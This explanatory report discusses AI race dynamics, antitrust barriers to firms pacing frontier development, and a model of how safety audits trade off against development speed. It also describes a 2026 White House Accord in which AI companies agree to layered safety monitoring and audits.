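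Firms' motives for wanting regulation are hard to judge from their statements. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms have an honest commercial reason to want it, because a common rule frees each of them from having to match its rivals' speed. But a firm that wanted to protect its lead would also ask for regulation. If that firm supported a rule that let followers catch up, that would be better evidence that it was concerned about safety.

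Competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to pace development voluntarily, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products is close to the collusion the law exists to prevent. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses AI companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest how firms could hold safety talks in the meantime.

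Gan distinguishes an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output. In the model, slower research also frees computing power for customers, but the model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. The Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, though this doesn't guarantee that it would approve a pacing agreement. If the government imposed the limit itself, the firms would not need an agreement with each other.

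Choi and colleagues found that several competition authorities had published reports on the market for large AI models, but that none had systematically examined how competition affects safety.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safety checks:

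1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and no limit on speed.

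The accord therefore leaves each firm's gain from arriving early unchanged. Its audits might persuade firms to do more safety research, but in Gan's model firms respond by moving faster, which offsets part of the added safety. If every firm raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, while the share used for capability research would rise from 50% to 75%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster development would cancel about 26% to 34% of the benefit.

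Even so, this is a sizable reduction in risk, and the accord could lead to something stronger. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and its text allows for the measures to become law. The outside auditors may be the most useful part, because firms that agree to slow down need to know what their rivals are developing in secret. For now, the accord doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find.
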